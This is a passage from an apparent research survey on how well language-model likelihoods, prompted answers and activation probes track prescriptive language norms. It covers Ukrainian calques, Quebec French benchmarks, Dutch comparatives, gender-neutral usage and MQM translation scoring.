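| Adjective agreement | 0.897 | 0.987 | 0.970 | 0.993 |
| Numeral and noun | 0.907 | 0.957 | 0.937 | 0.983 |
| Verb government | 0.833 | 0.733 | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| Calques | 0.772 | 0.940 | 0.853 | 0.951 |
| Vocative | 0.247 | 0.510 | 0.267 | 0.560 |
| All pairs | 0.766 | 0.868 | 0.801 | 0.889 |

Further training corrected 164 of Lapa's answers and made 37 correct ones wrong, and about 70% of the net gain came from vocatives. Babarytskyi and colleagues conclude that adaptation fixes specific weaknesses instead of slightly improving everything. The unchanged control score is weak evidence for this, because both starting models were already at or near 100% and had little room to improve. The large gains on vocatives and calques are better evidence. The MamayLM comparison is also hard to interpret, because its developers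 merged models and list two versions of Gemma as its base.

Scores on verb government did not improve in either comparison. MamayLM's 10-point drop is a difference of six sentences, which could easily be chance, but the best score on these pairs, 0.867, came from a multilingual model with only 2 billion parameters. Learning this rule may not require more exposure to Ukrainian.

Among the hard calques, adaptation nearly or completely fixed «наводити приклад» and «складати іспит» but had little effect on «порушити питання» and «бувай». The researchers attribute the difference to register. They consider «підняти питання» standard in journalism and «пока» ubiquitous in informal writing, so the web pages used for adaptation contain plenty of both, and a model trained on those pages learns the calques along with the rest of Ukrainian usage.

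The explanation fits the theory, but the contrast between items depends on very few sentences. With three adapted models and four sentences for each calque, 0.25 means 3 correct answers out of 12, and the 0.58 for «брати до уваги» means 7 out of 12. For a deployed system, the researchers recommend a simple check against a list of the entrenched calques, which takes little work because the list is short. The check also works when likelihood favors the incorrect form, because it is based on the handbooks.

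### What instruction tuning does to the scores

Instruction-tuned models did slightly worse than base models when scored by probability. For the six models scored both before and after tuning, mean accuracy fell from 0.686 to 0.648. The multilingual base models averaged 0.702 and the tuned ones 0.672, but these averages cover different models. The tuned group includes several with no base version in the study, and the base group includes the 12-billion-parameter Gemma.

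Tuning did not specifically make these models more tolerant of colloquial Ukrainian. Accuracy also fell on the control, which tests agreement errors that are wrong by any handbook. It dropped from 0.917 to 0.790 for the smallest Llama model and from 0.973 to 0.853 for the next size up. On the vocative, where base models were almost always wrong, four of the six improved slightly after tuning. Results far above or below chance tended to move toward it, as one would expect if tuning mainly made the comparison noisier.

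The effect extends beyond Ukrainian. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2026) tested subject–verb agreement with more than 128,000 pairs in 101 languages. Models did better when they were larger and when the language was more frequent in their training data, but training after the prediction stage could make them worse. Researchers studying what likelihood reveals about a norm should therefore score the base model where one is available, even if people will use the tuned version.

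### Asking which sentence is standard

The direct question gives a second measure of the same knowledge. The model saw the two sentences labelled with letters and a question in Ukrainian about which one conformed to the standard, and the researchers compared the log-probabilities of the two letters as answers. Let $q$ be the question, and $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$ the letters of the normative and the proscribed sentence. A positive margin then means that the model leans towards the norm:

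$$m(q) = \log \frac{P(\ell^+ \mid q)}{P(\ell^- \mid q)}$$

They asked every question twice, once with the sentences in each order, and counted the answer as correct if the average of the two margins was positive. They also recorded order consistency, the share of pairs for which the model chose the same sentence both times. Choosing letters at random would give about 0.5. Order consistency averaged 0.242 and was below 0.05 for ten of the 19 models, which almost always gave the same letter whichever sentence it labelled.

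Babarytskyi and colleagues conclude that the prompted accuracy of such a model measures its preference for a position rather than its grasp of the norm. They cite the 12-billion-parameter base version of Gemma, which had the third-highest prompted accuracy (0.846) but an order consistency of only 0.192. Their conclusion holds for a single presentation, but averaging the margins over both orders, as they do, removes much of the problem. Suppose the content of the sentences contributes $c$ to the margin and a preference for the first letter contributes $b$. The margin is then $c + b$ in one order and $c - b$ in the other, and the average is $c$. If $b$ outweighs $c$, the model gives the same letter in both orders, but the average still has the sign of $c$.

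A model with no information about the norm would score about 0.5, not 0.846. On the pairs that Gemma answered consistently, it was always right. Lapa-12b-pt had an order consistency of zero and a prompted accuracy of 0.758, so it too seems to have information about the norm that does not show in its stated answers. However, a user who asks such a model only once gets an answer determined by the order of the options.

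Instruction tuning made models more consistent. No base model was consistent in even a fifth of pairs, while four tuned models passed the researchers' preset threshold of 0.6. For three of these four, asking the model directly and comparing sentence probabilities gave statistically indistinguishable accuracy. The fourth, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, was more accurate by probability (0.766 against 0.731). The tuned version of Lapa narrowly missed the threshold, but when asked, it identified the standard sentence in 98.6% of pairs, ten points more than by probability, so at least for this model, likelihood is the poorer guide to what it has learned about the norm.

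Models scored much lower on a multiple-choice test prepared by linguists and Ukraine's National Commission for State Language Standards. Babarytskyi and colleagues report that the best model answered 59.6% of the test's 347 questions correctly, compared with about 22% for guessing. For each question, the model must pick the row of words that contains no errors, which can require up to a dozen judgments. The two results are compatible, because a model that makes each judgment with 95% accuracy would get all twelve right only 54% of the time if its errors were independent.

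### Rules from Quebec's language office

Quebec has a codified norm backed by public policy. The *Politique éditoriale de la Vitrine linguistique* (2022), published by the Office québécois de la langue française, cites articles of the province's language charter that put the office in charge of terminology and of promoting French in government and business. The office also publishes a free online bank of usage advice.

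*QFrBLiMP* (Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,761 minimal pairs covering 20 kinds of rule, made by altering sentences from an official Quebec language resource. Twelve native speakers of Quebec French judged every pair. Larger models generally chose the sentence marked correct more often, but all of them failed on phenomena that the researchers say require deep semantic understanding.

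A preprint of the study gives results for each kind of rule. The table shows the range for ten models that predict text from left to right, next to how often the majority of speakers agreed with the key. The sentence that the preprint treats as correct comes first.

| Rule | Example | Models | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part negation | je ne pouvais pas / je pouvais pas | 89–96% | 93% |
| "De" before an adjective | de nouveaux règlements / des nouveaux règlements | 86–94% | 90% |
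| Choice of preposition | merci de m'avoir aidé / merci pour m'avoir aidé | 80–84% | 80% |
| Standard words | ancien toxicomane / ancien addict | 62–75% | 81% |
| Orphan prepositions | la tête contre semble / la tête contre elle semble | 21–60% | 84% |

Lack of semantic understanding is a poor explanation for the fourth row. "Toxicomane" and "addict" both mean a drug addict in the example, so even a model that understands both words perfectly has to know that an authority discourages the English loanword. The preprint itself describes avoiding anglicisms as a matter of prescriptive style and word choice more than of grammar. The office's policy also determines what the advice contains. According to its *Présentation des rectifications de l’orthographe*, the usage bank leaves out English loanwords that the office's terminology dictionary does not favour, in keeping with its mission to promote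 French.

Usage is a simpler explanation for these results. People often use loanwords when writing in French, so the models favour the office's choice less reliably. Omitting "ne" from a negation is common in speech but much rarer in edited writing, and the models closely follow the rule that requires it. Even Lucie, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in French, chose the standard word in only 66% of the preprint's pairs.

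Orphan prepositions are prepositions left without an object. The preprint's example is "La poutre que Michel s'est cogné la tête contre semble très dure", literally "The beam that Michel hit his head against seems very hard". The preprint describes the rule as requiring an object after the preposition, yet it marks the version with the object "elle" as the error. Standard French would usually have "La poutre contre laquelle Michel s'est cogné la tête" instead of either version, so it is hard to say which norm this pair tests.

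If the printed example reflects the key, the models' low scores are easy to explain without semantics. Written French nearly always supplies an object after "contre", so "semble" is very unlikely to follow it directly. Canadian speakers may be more used to such sentences. Therrien (2023), a thesis on the French of Lafontaine, a small town in Ontario, shows that speakers there can leave prepositions without an object much as English speakers do. The preprint also describes the rule as rare in most training text, which would explain the low scores by frequency.

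Length normalisation would make these pairs harder. In an invented example, the rest of the sentence has 15 tokens and a log-probability of −60. "Semble" has a probability of 0.02 directly after "contre", while "elle" has 0.2 and "semble" after it has 0.05. The version without "elle" has the higher total, −63.9 against −64.6, but the lower average per token, −3.99 against −3.80. The extra pronoun raises the longer sentence's average because it is easy to predict. Researchers could test this by scoring each pair by both total and average log-probability, and could test the frequency explanation by counting both constructions in written and spoken French.

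The best model on these pairs, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, scored 60.32%. Judging from the percentages, there were only 63 pairs, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 48% to 72%, which includes chance. The speakers' 84% is clearly higher, but the gap may not be permanent, since the smallest model scored 21%.

Another difficulty for the whole benchmark is that its source sentences are online, so a model may have been trained on them in their normative form. That would raise its score even if it had not learned the rule, including for rules that most writers ignore.

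### Learning the norm from labels

The Quebec researchers Beauchemin and Khoury (2025) also collected 25,153 single sentences labelled for acceptability in *QFrCoLA*, plus 2,675 from outside the main set's domain. They chose the sentences to illustrate linguistic norms rather than speakers' intuitions. They then compared models they had trained on labelled examples with large language models that classified sentences without seeing any. A trained model did best on average on the Quebec sentences. The large models performed poorly across these and seven similar collections.

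This test measured classification, not likelihood, so the large models' probabilities could track the norm despite a poor result. The result shows that labels provide information that prediction alone had not made readily available. A label can mark a common form as wrong, whereas ordinary text only shows that people use it. However, labels are expensive, and those in this collection apply to one institution's version of French.

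### Speakers know the rules too

Comparisons with speakers and with rule books overlap, because most speakers learned prescriptive rules at school. The linguist Ralf Vogel uses the term "grammatical taboos" for constructions that German speakers commonly use but that prescriptive grammar stigmatises, and has studied how prescription affects acceptability judgments of them. A low rating for such a sentence may reflect how it sounds to the speaker, what a teacher once said about it, or both.

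Schools teach Dutch speakers to say "groter dan" for "bigger than", but many people say "groter als", which prescriptive grammar rejects. In an eye-tracking experiment by Ferdy Hubers and colleagues (2020), people read the rejected form more slowly than the taught one, and a plainly ungrammatical alternative more slowly still. Readers differed considerably from one another. In simpler experiments, Dutch and German participants decided whether two sentences were identical, and they responded to the rejected comparatives much as they did to ungrammatical sentences.

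These readers evidently do not treat the proscribed form as just another variant, even though it is common. Likelihood may miss that distinction, because the text a model learns from shows how often people write "groter als" but contains little direct evidence that people disapprove of it, apart from passages that discuss the rule. The experiments measured reading times rather than acceptability ratings, so they do not establish how far a rating would fall.

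Teaching a rule can also create new errors. In another study, Hubers and colleagues tested Dutch secondary-school students at three educational levels and found that many used "dan" in comparisons of equality, where the norm requires "als". Students on the pre-university track knew the taught rule better than the others but still overextended it. A model trained on educated writing could learn these overcorrections along with the correct forms, so a writer's schooling may be a poor measure of how closely a text follows the norm.

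The wording of a question determines which of a speaker's standards a researcher measures. The Quebec speakers had to choose the sentence they considered "bien écrite", or well written. Like the question for the Ukrainian raters, this wording encourages people to recall school rules instead of reporting what they would naturally say.

Even with that prompt, the Quebec majority departed from the key in a fifth of the pairs on choosing a preposition, about as often as the models did. Speakers and models may not have departed from it in the same pairs, but the similar totals make it risky to call every such departure a model failure. To separate usage from the codified norm, a researcher could ask comparable groups of speakers which sentence sounds natural and which one an examiner would accept. If likelihood tracks usage, it should match the answers about naturalness better wherever the two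 sets differ.

### Whose standard, and from which year

A language can have several standards, and anyone writing a test of correctness has to choose one. Beauchemin and colleagues compared their Quebec pairs with the French part of MultiBLiMP and found that most models did significantly worse on Quebec French, while the most capable ones did not. (The preprint's text had said that nearly every model did better on the Quebec pairs.) The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the variety of French, because the MultiBLiMP pairs test only subject–verb agreement. The Quebec set also includes anglicisms and complicated relative clauses, which would be harder in any variety, and some of the rules it tests, such as two-part negation, are also standard in France.

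*Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2026) tests whether models understand expressions from Quebec and from France. Of 111 models, 65.77% did significantly worse on the Quebec idioms and only 9.0% did better on them. This suggests that skill in the French of France, which has more text, does not automatically carry over to Quebec French, and a model's probabilities are likely to favour the French of France too. However, the test measures comprehension, not likelihood, and the two sets of idioms may differ in difficulty for other reasons.

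Likelihood can also mislead when a dialect has no codified standard. Therrien documents that speakers in Lafontaine follow consistent rules about where a preposition can appear without an object, but a model trained mostly on standard French will assign their sentences low probabilities. Those low probabilities may be useful to an editor of a government notice, but a researcher studying the dialect's grammar would be wrong to infer from them that the sentences are ill-formed.

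Standards also change on particular dates, and usage follows more slowly. The 2019 Ukrainian orthography replaced «проект» ("project") with «проєкт». Decades of text contain the older spelling, so a model trained on all of it could give «проект» the higher probability long after schools and publishers had switched. In French, reforms proposed in 1990 introduced new spellings for words that many people still write in the traditional way. A test pair that treats one of these spellings as an error measures agreement with a spelling policy, so a fair test would accept both where the relevant authority does.

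In English, by contrast, an authority has changed its rule to match usage. Until 2012, the Associated Press told journalists not to use "hopefully" to mean "it is hoped", as in "Hopefully, the trial will end soon". When it accepted the usage that year, the correct answer in a test based on its stylebook would have changed, even though the sentence and any model's score for it stayed the same. A test of disputed English usage therefore has to specify which edition of which handbook its answers come from.

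## Asking the model and reading its internal states

The text that models learn from includes grammar guides, stylebooks, teachers' corrections and arguments over usage. A model may therefore have learned that handbooks condemn a phrase and still give that phrase a high probability in an ordinary sentence. Researchers look for such knowledge by asking the model about a sentence or by training a probe, which is a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input.

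### Questions and probabilities

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) checked whether models' answers about language match their probabilities. In the direct test, a model passed if it gave "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "\*Every child have studied". They also showed the model each sentence separately and asked whether it was good English, and showed it both together and asked which was better. They tried three wordings of each question on 735 pairs from BLiMP and SyntaxGym, using three models from the GPT-3 family and three smaller Flan-T5 models.

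Comparing probabilities was nearly always the most accurate method. Answers were more accurate when the prompt contained both sentences, at least for models that did better than chance. Simpler tasks, such as choosing between "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the", gave broadly similar results, with a few exceptions. The less a question resembled plain word prediction, the less its results correlated with those from measuring probabilities directly. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer does not prove that a model has failed to learn a rule. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) makes a similar comparison and argues that the extra work of handling a question hides what small models can do.

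However, the single-sentence test was stricter for answers than for probabilities. The direct method only had to rank the two sentences correctly, whereas the questions required a "Yes" for the good sentence and a "No" for the bad one. If a model gives "Yes" a 90% share for the good sentence and 70% for the bad one, it answers "Yes" both times and is right only half the time, even though those shares rank the sentences correctly.

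Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, removed this handicap by comparing the two shares. They asked whether each sentence $s$ was grammatically acceptable and scored it as

$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{P(\text{Yes} \mid s)}{P(\text{Yes} \mid s) + P(\text{No} \mid s)}$$

They also tried putting a statement before each sentence, such as "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable." The statement is identical for both members of a pair, so its own probability cancels, leaving an ordinary comparison of the two sentences' likelihoods given a statement that what follows is correct English. The table gives the percentage of BLiMP pairs that each method got right. Figures in every results column except the first are averages over five wordings.

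| Model | Sentence alone | Sentence after a statement | Choice of A or B | "Yes" shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, base | 79.6 | 84.4 | 77.4 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3, tuned | 77.1 | 83.5 | 81.9 | 88.9 |
| Mixtral, base | 82.5 | 84.0 | 76.5 | 84.1 |
| Mixtral, tuned | 82.3 | 83.5 | 80.5 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2, base | 80.4 | 83.9 | 80.8 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2, tuned | 79.7 | 80.1 | 82.5 | 86.8 |

The majority vote of 20 people matched the key in 88.6% of pairs, so two of these models did slightly better than this vote when asked in the right way. On a Chinese benchmark, the introductory statement gave the best result for every model. Both findings qualify Hu and Levy's conclusion. Asking a model questions can reveal more than the probability of the bare sentence does, but the result depends on how the researcher scores the answers.

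How well each method works also depends on training. Instruction tuning lowered Llama 3's accuracy by 2.5 points when the researchers scored the sentence alone, but raised it by 15.3 points when they compared "Yes" shares. Tuning lowered Qwen2's accuracy with both methods. Asking for a letter worked less well, partly because models tended to choose one letter, as the Ukrainian models did when they gave the same letter in both orders.

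Comparing "Yes" shares was also much less sensitive to differences in length between the two sentences. This method and the introductory statement succeeded on different kinds of error, so Ide and colleagues combined them by majority vote, which raised Qwen2's accuracy to 90.2%. Both methods had trouble when the bad sentence contained the same words in a different order, as in "What reports did Rose hate and James find?" and "\*What did Rose hate reports and James find?" Average accuracy was 71.6% on such pairs and 87.9% on the rest, whereas people scored 83.1% and 89.7%.

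All of these methods still require a second version of the sentence. Without one, an editor has only the model's plain "Yes" or "No", the answer most affected by a tendency to say yes.

### Linguists' labels and laypeople's answers

A model's answers may agree with experts, with ordinary speakers or with both. Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024) measured ChatGPT's agreement with each group in *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, using 148 contrasts from *Linguistic Inquiry*. Linguists had published a verdict on each contrast, and in 2013 Jon Sprouse and two colleagues had collected judgments of the same sentences from 936 people.

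The researchers told an early version of ChatGPT to act as a linguist and repeated each item 50 times in fresh sessions. ChatGPT rated sentences against a reference sentence, rated them from 1 to 7, or chose the better of two. In the table, agreement with linguists is the share of contrasts in which ChatGPT significantly favored the sentence the linguists preferred. The ranges come from different statistical tests.

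| Task | Correlation of ChatGPT with laypeople | ChatGPT's agreement with linguists | Laypeople's agreement with linguists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating against a reference | 0.69 | 73–91% | 86–92% |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 0.72 | 75–95% | 87–93% |
| Choosing between two | 0.39 | 88–89% | 91–94% |

Qiu and colleagues' main result comes from a test of the choice task that allows for differences between individual sentences. ChatGPT scored 89% and laypeople 91%, but they made different mistakes. More than 90% of people preferred "Who the hell asked who out?" to "\*Who asked who the hell out?", but ChatGPT chose the second more than 90% of the time. It also usually chose "They knew and we saw Mark would skip work" over the version with "that" before "Mark". The researchers found no pattern in such failures.

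These reversals help explain why the correlation with laypeople is only 0.39 when there are two options. Ceiling effects probably contribute too, since people and ChatGPT were both nearly always right on many pairs, which leaves little variation to correlate. For the rating tasks, part of the correlation arises because people and ChatGPT both rated the ungrammatical half of the sentences lower.

*Evaluating Grammatical Well-Formedness in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Duan and Cai, 2024) had ChatGPT rate the sentences that Lau and colleagues had translated out of English and back. Its average ratings had correlations of 0.81 to 0.84 with people's, depending on the scale. On the same sentences, SLOR scores from Lau and colleagues' recurrent network had reached 0.53, and a single person's ratings about 0.7. The improvement is not necessarily due to asking for ratings, because ChatGPT is a far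 more capable model than that network and could have seen people's ratings in training, since they had been public for years. Not every model can answer well, either. Vicuna, a smaller open model, called most sentences "somewhat natural" however badly translation had damaged them, and its correlation on the four-point scale was 0.49.

*Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm* (Liu and Reiter, 2026) repeated the choice task with GPT-3.5 and four newer models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of them matched the linguists' verdicts more often than people did. Liu and Reiter describe this as a tendency towards over-acceptance, but a model that must choose one of two sentences cannot accept too many, so a high score means only that it agrees with the linguists.

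The study is therefore a clear case where expert and lay standards differ. Claude scored almost perfectly against the linguists' verdicts, so its pattern of scores was the furthest from laypeople's. Llama's was the closest. Every model did worst on binding, the rules about whom words like "herself" can refer to. Replacing the detailed instruction to act as a linguist with a short one to act as an ordinary participant made little difference, so naming a role is apparently not enough to switch a model between expert and lay judgment. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may respond differently.

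### What models treat as "correct"

Linguists' labels concern grammar, but English speakers also disagree about usage for social reasons. In those cases, the wording of a question can change which form a model favours. In *Do language models practice what they preach?*, Watson, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested nine models, the newest being the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on gender-neutral role nouns such as "congressperson" and the use of "they" for one named person.

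Their measure is the neutral form's share of the probability of all the available forms. If $i$ is the context, $V$ the set of forms and $v_r$ the neutral one, then

$$p(\text{reform} \mid i) = \frac{p(v_r \mid i)}{\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid i)}$$

In "Hayden left ___ computer on", suppose that "their" has a probability of 0.01, "her" 0.04 and "his" 0.05. The neutral share is then 0.01 out of 0.10, or 10%.

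One experiment varied the instructions given before asking a model for the best word. Some asked for language that was "correct", "natural" or similar. Others asked the model to sound progressive or conservative, or to reflect an associated attitude, such as using inclusive language or respecting traditional values. For pronouns, asking for correct or natural language produced a share of neutral choices closer to the share for sounding conservative than for sounding progressive. For role nouns, the results were mixed. When the comparison used attitudes instead of political labels, the shares were closer to the conservative ones in almost every case.

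Watson and colleagues interpret this as a conservative bias in what the models treat as correct. A simpler possibility is that asking for "correct" language changes nothing, and the neutral share is low because singular "they" for a named person is uncommon in most text. Comparing each instruction with no instruction would help separate the two explanations. Either way, a user who asks for correct English may get the established form without learning that people disagree about it.

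The other experiment compared plain sentences with versions that drew attention to the choice of words. The table shows the approximate share of neutral pronouns for an average sentence and name, calculated from the published regression estimates on the assumption that they are in log-odds.

| Model | Plain sentence | After a request for gender-inclusive language | After a note that the person uses "they/them" |
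|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-curie-001) | 8% | 14% | 69% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 2% | 3% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 4% | 7% | 80% |

All four models rarely use "they" by default but often do after an explicit note about the person. Only the GPT-3.5 model responds strongly to a general principle. This may be because it had further training on instructions and human feedback, while the other three only predict text. But the Flan-T5 models also had instruction tuning and hardly responded.

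A smaller change, asking for the "best" word instead of the "most likely" one, also increased the estimated neutral share for both role nouns and pronouns in all the GPT and Llama models. A chatbot could therefore recommend inclusive language when someone asks about it and still write "his" in the next email. Watson and colleagues varied the context, but they did not test this directly by asking models to state a principle and then checking whether the models followed it.

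### Reading the activations

A probe avoids the problem of wording because it does not require the model to answer anything. As a model reads a sentence, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers. Wang and colleagues took the list for the last token, $h$, and trained a classifier to give each number a weight:

$$p(\text{grammatical} \mid s) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The model itself does not change.

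The classifier's training set contained 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and old books, plus a damaged copy of nearly every one. A program made the copies by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five, or shuffling five neighbouring words. For example, deletion turned "What is his usual food, Nelly?" into "What his , Nelly?" The labels came from this procedure, so no linguist had to judge the sentences. Claude Opus 4.6 rated about 94% of a sample of 5,000 damaged copies unacceptable.

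The table compares the probe with length-normalised likelihood for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The probe learned only from English.

| Test | Likelihood | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| English, BLiMP, pooled (AUC) | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| English, BLiMP, pairs correct | 75% | 88% |
| Swedish (AUC) | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch, pooled (AUC) | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Dutch, pairs correct | 86% | 84% |
| Italian (AUC) | 0.56 | 0.70 |
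| Russian (AUC) | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese (AUC) | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chinese, pooled (AUC) | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Chinese, pairs correct | 62% | 75% |

The largest gains are on unpaired sentences, where differences in subject matter distort likelihood most. If the scores are normally distributed, the best threshold would classify about 72% of sentences correctly at an AUC of 0.79, compared with 56% at an AUC of 0.58. This is a considerable improvement, but the probe is still too unreliable for checking real documents. The Swedish result may also overstate the probe's accuracy, because the bad sentences in that collection were made by deleting a word or swapping two neighbouring words, and these errors are similar to the ones the probe learned to detect.

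Likelihood did better than the probe on Dutch pairs for all four models tested, by 2 to 9 percentage points. Comparing sentences in pairs removes likelihood's main disadvantage, and the model's probabilities draw on all the Dutch in its training data, whereas the probe's weights were learned from English. Likelihood also did better on some English pairs. For sentences with omitted words, it was right in 82% to 89% of pairs, compared with 71% to 78% for the probe. The probe did better on words such as "ever", with 80% to 91% of pairs right, compared with 67% to 72% for likelihood.

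Wang and colleagues tested whether the probe had merely learned which sentences make sense, using pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". Both are grammatical, but the first is more plausible. The probe separated such sentences less well than likelihood did, as expected if it responds mainly to grammar. Its scores also correlated only weakly to moderately with likelihood on the English tests, from 0.09 to 0.47. The researchers then gave the same base models a few examples and asked them to classify sentences. The models' answers were less accurate than the probe on every English collection.

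### A single direction for grammaticality

Li and Kim used an even simpler probe on 25 models. They averaged the activations for grammatical sentences and for ungrammatical ones, and took the difference between the averages as a direction:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{grammatical}} - \mu_{\text{ungrammatical}}$$

They calculated the direction $\theta$ from examples in linguistics papers and a textbook. After centring the activations, they classified a new sentence with activations $x$ as grammatical if $\theta \cdot x$ was positive. They tested this on BLiMP's 67 sets, counting a set as a success if accuracy was significantly higher than with shuffled labels and the difference was at least five percentage points. The smallest model succeeded on 13% of sets and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 94%.

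A probe can succeed by this definition without being highly accurate. Even in five of the strongest models, successful English probes classified only about two-thirds of sentences correctly. On pairs, the probe's average accuracy ranged from 13 points below probability's to 7 points above it, and larger models had the better results.

The most useful experiment for the question of norms separated grammaticality from probability. Li and Kim calculated the direction from the least probable fifth of grammatical sentences and the most probable fifth of ungrammatical ones. A probe that detected only probability would then classify improbable sentences as grammatical, so it should fail on new sentences. But average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model, and in some models it rose.

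Meaning had a small effect, with probes fitted to plausible sentences on average about one point less accurate on implausible ones. A direction learned from English also worked to some extent in French, German, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese, most reliably in the Llama models. Together with Wang and colleagues' results, these findings are good evidence against Katzir's claim that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is foreign to language models. To show that a model uses the distinction when it writes, researchers would still have to alter the activations along this direction and see whether the model's output became more or less grammatical.

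### Fluent but proscribed

None of these probe experiments tests a codified norm. The Ukrainian calque «підняти питання» ("raise a question") has no missing, extra or misplaced words and violates no rule of syntax. A probe trained on damaged text should rate it as highly as the recommended «порушити питання», and that would be correct as a judgment of grammar. Li and Kim's examples include subtler errors, but linguists consider those sentences ungrammatical too, and none is a form that most people use despite a handbook's objection.

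A test of norms would need grammatical sentences that vary independently in frequency and correctness. The table shows the score each kind of detector should give.

| Sentence | Detects common usage | Detects damaged grammar | Detects the codified norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and accepted | High | High | High |
| Rare but accepted | Low | High | High |
| Common but proscribed | High | High | Low |
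| Rare and proscribed | Low | High | Low |

Researchers could adapt Li and Kim's method by fitting a probe to rare accepted sentences and common proscribed ones, after checking the frequencies in a corpus. They would then test the probe on all four combinations of frequency and acceptability. A probe that had learned only to favour rare forms would fail on common accepted sentences and on rare proscribed ones.

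The test sentences should contain expressions that were not in the fitting set. Otherwise the probe could memorise that «підняти» is bad before «питання», and its success would not show that the model already encoded this information. A stronger test would be to fit the probe to calques and then test it on violations of another rule, such as which case a Ukrainian verb requires.

A probe could also use formality as a shortcut. «Пока» ("bye") is informal as well as proscribed, so the probe could classify it as incorrect because of its tone. The accepted sentences should include informal ones, and the proscribed sentences should include phrases common in serious newspapers. Researchers would also need the usual comparison with a probe trained on shuffled labels.

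Such a probe might fail even if the model has learned the rules. Ungrammatical sentences may share a property that a single direction can capture, but the phrases a handbook rejects may have little else in common, and the model could have learned about each one separately. Asking the model about the same phrases would help to show whether it has learned the rules this way or not at all, if researchers vary the wording and the order of the options.

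The existing Ukrainian test is too small for the experiment. Its seven hard calques appear in only four sentences each, whereas Li and Kim normally used 1,600 sentences to fit a single probe.

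## Comparisons with professional translators and correctors

A handbook that rejects «підняти питання» also gives the phrase to use instead. Translators and copy-editors seldom have a single correct answer to work from, because there are many good ways to translate a sentence or revise a clumsy paragraph. They mark the problems in a text and judge how serious they are. Researchers have compared likelihood with such judgments mainly in machine translation and grammatical error correction.

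### How translators score errors

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for recording translation errors, came out of two EU research projects. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) adapted it for professional translators who read each segment, usually a sentence, within its document. The translators highlight up to five errors per segment and give each one a severity and a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style. A major error is a real mistake in translation or grammar, a minor error is a small imperfection, and a neutral error is a matter of taste.

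| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled for marking single errors | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral error | 0 |

A segment's score is the average of the raters' totals, so 0 is perfect and 25 is the worst possible. For example, a machine translated the German sentence "Der Ausbruch sei 'mit Ansage' gekommen", which describes an outbreak that people could see coming, as "The outbreak came 'with announcement'". Suppose that one rater marks a major mistranslation (5 points), another marks the same error and a minor fault in the quotation marks (5.1), and a third marks only a minor awkwardness of style (1). The score is then 11.1 / 3 = 3.7. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and the power to tell systems apart.

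They used the scheme to re-examine results from WMT, an annual conference that runs translation competitions. The table shows how five of the ten English–German entries ranked under four kinds of evaluation. Researchers and translators gave the original ratings for this language pair.

| Entry | Competition | Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, MQM | MQM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
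| Human translation B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Human translation A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku (machine) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.02 |
| OPPO (machine) | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2.25 |

The most telling entry is the paraphrase, an existing translation that linguists had reworded as freely as they could. It came last in the competition, but professionals placed it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues take this as evidence that crowd workers favour literal translations, which are easier to check. For Chinese–English, where crowd workers did the competition's ratings, they rated only one human translation and ranked it last of nine, while professionals using MQM ranked it second of ten.

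Professional judgments also show that fluency is a small part of translation quality. The English–German machine translations averaged 2.41 penalty points per segment, of which accuracy errors contributed 1.49 and fluency errors 0.32. A perfect measure of fluency would therefore reflect about 13% of the total penalty. A language model that scores only the translation cannot detect a fluent mistranslation, so researchers use the likelihood that a translation model assigns to the output given the source sentence.

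Professionals disagree as well. Individual raters' average scores differed from the overall mean by up to about 20% in the English–German data and up to about 30% in the Chinese–English data. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) applied MQM to 60 machine translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen. At least two experts marked each translation and then met to settle every difference over an error's type or severity. WMT's general translation task has since replaced MQM with another scheme, ESA, according to *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026).

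### The empty translation

Before large language models, the leading translation systems were neural networks trained on pairs of source sentences and translations. Like other language models, such a network scores a translation $y$ by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens, but each log-probability also depends on the source sentence $x$.

The obvious way to translate is to output the most probable translation $y$, called the mode. No computer can check every candidate, so most systems used beam search, which builds translations from left to right and keeps only the few most probable unfinished ones at each step.

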